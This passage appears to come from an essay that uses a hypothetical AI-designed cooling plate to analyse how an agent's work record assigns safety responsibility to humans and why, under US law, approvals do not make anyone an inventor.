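|---|---|---|
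| Two years earlier | The standing instruction to coat metal parts that carry coolant | The engineer |
| Preparation | The responsibility map, signed by everyone it names | The managers and reviewers |
| Launch | Signed permission for the agent to look for improvements to any of the company's parts, with a budget and an end date | The research director |
| Launch | The agent's identifier and model version | The company as operator, and the AI developer |
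| Choosing a problem | The agent's note that some battery cells run hot, with the data behind it | No human |
| Design | Forty plates, the reasons for rejecting 39, and the first appearance of the channels and the ratio | No human |
| Simulation | A request to another firm's agent, signed by both companies, and a signed fingerprint of the results | The other firm |
| Testing | The agent's test plan and the flow meter's readings | The technician in charge of the test rig |
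| Patent filing | Approval to file, and evidence that nobody had opened the design | The patent manager |
| Release | Approval to sell the plate, and the summary that the approver read | The head of product safety |

When the battery burns, an investigator can compare the plate with the released design and trace the failure back from there. Suppose the test plan called only for clean coolant, although coolant in cars picks up small particles, and the agent's summary did not mention this. The head of product safety approved the plate without asking for the test plan, and the research director had not required a human to review it.

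The agent chose the problem and designed the plate without human involvement, but this work can still be traced to the research director, who had given the agent permission to do both. The director decided to let an agent develop parts without an engineer's supervision, although the director did not choose the channels. The head of product safety is separately responsible for deciding to sell the plate after reading only a summary.

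Whether the head of product safety or the research director satisfies the tracing condition depends on facts about their jobs. If the head of product safety had the training and time to examine the test plan, they were in a position to understand the risk, even if they never looked. If the company expected them to approve forty designs a day, they probably were not in that position. The research director may then be the better candidate, if the director had good reason to know what unsupervised agents can miss.

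The record would be useful even if nobody deserved much blame. The company could use it to find all the other plates that the agent had tested only with clean coolant, and warn the customers who bought them.

### Why the record does not supply an inventor

The research director launched the agent, the head of product safety released the plate, and the patent manager approved the application, but none of them thought of the branching channels or the ratio. Under US law, signing a permission or an approval is not conception, and neither is paying for the research.

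The company could adopt a new rule making the research director answerable for everything the agent designs. If the director accepted it, he or she would have to explain the plate to an investigator. But accepting responsibility later would not make the director an inventor, because conception depends on what someone had in mind before the invention was complete.

A trace can still help establish inventorship by showing that a human contributed. In version B, it could preserve the constraints that the engineer wrote before the agent found a solution. That contribution might satisfy a German court but not an American one.

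In version D, the complete record is strong evidence that no human conceived claim 1, and gaps in it would tend to protect the patent. Until the law changes, patent lawyers and safety engineers may therefore give the company opposite advice about how much to write down.
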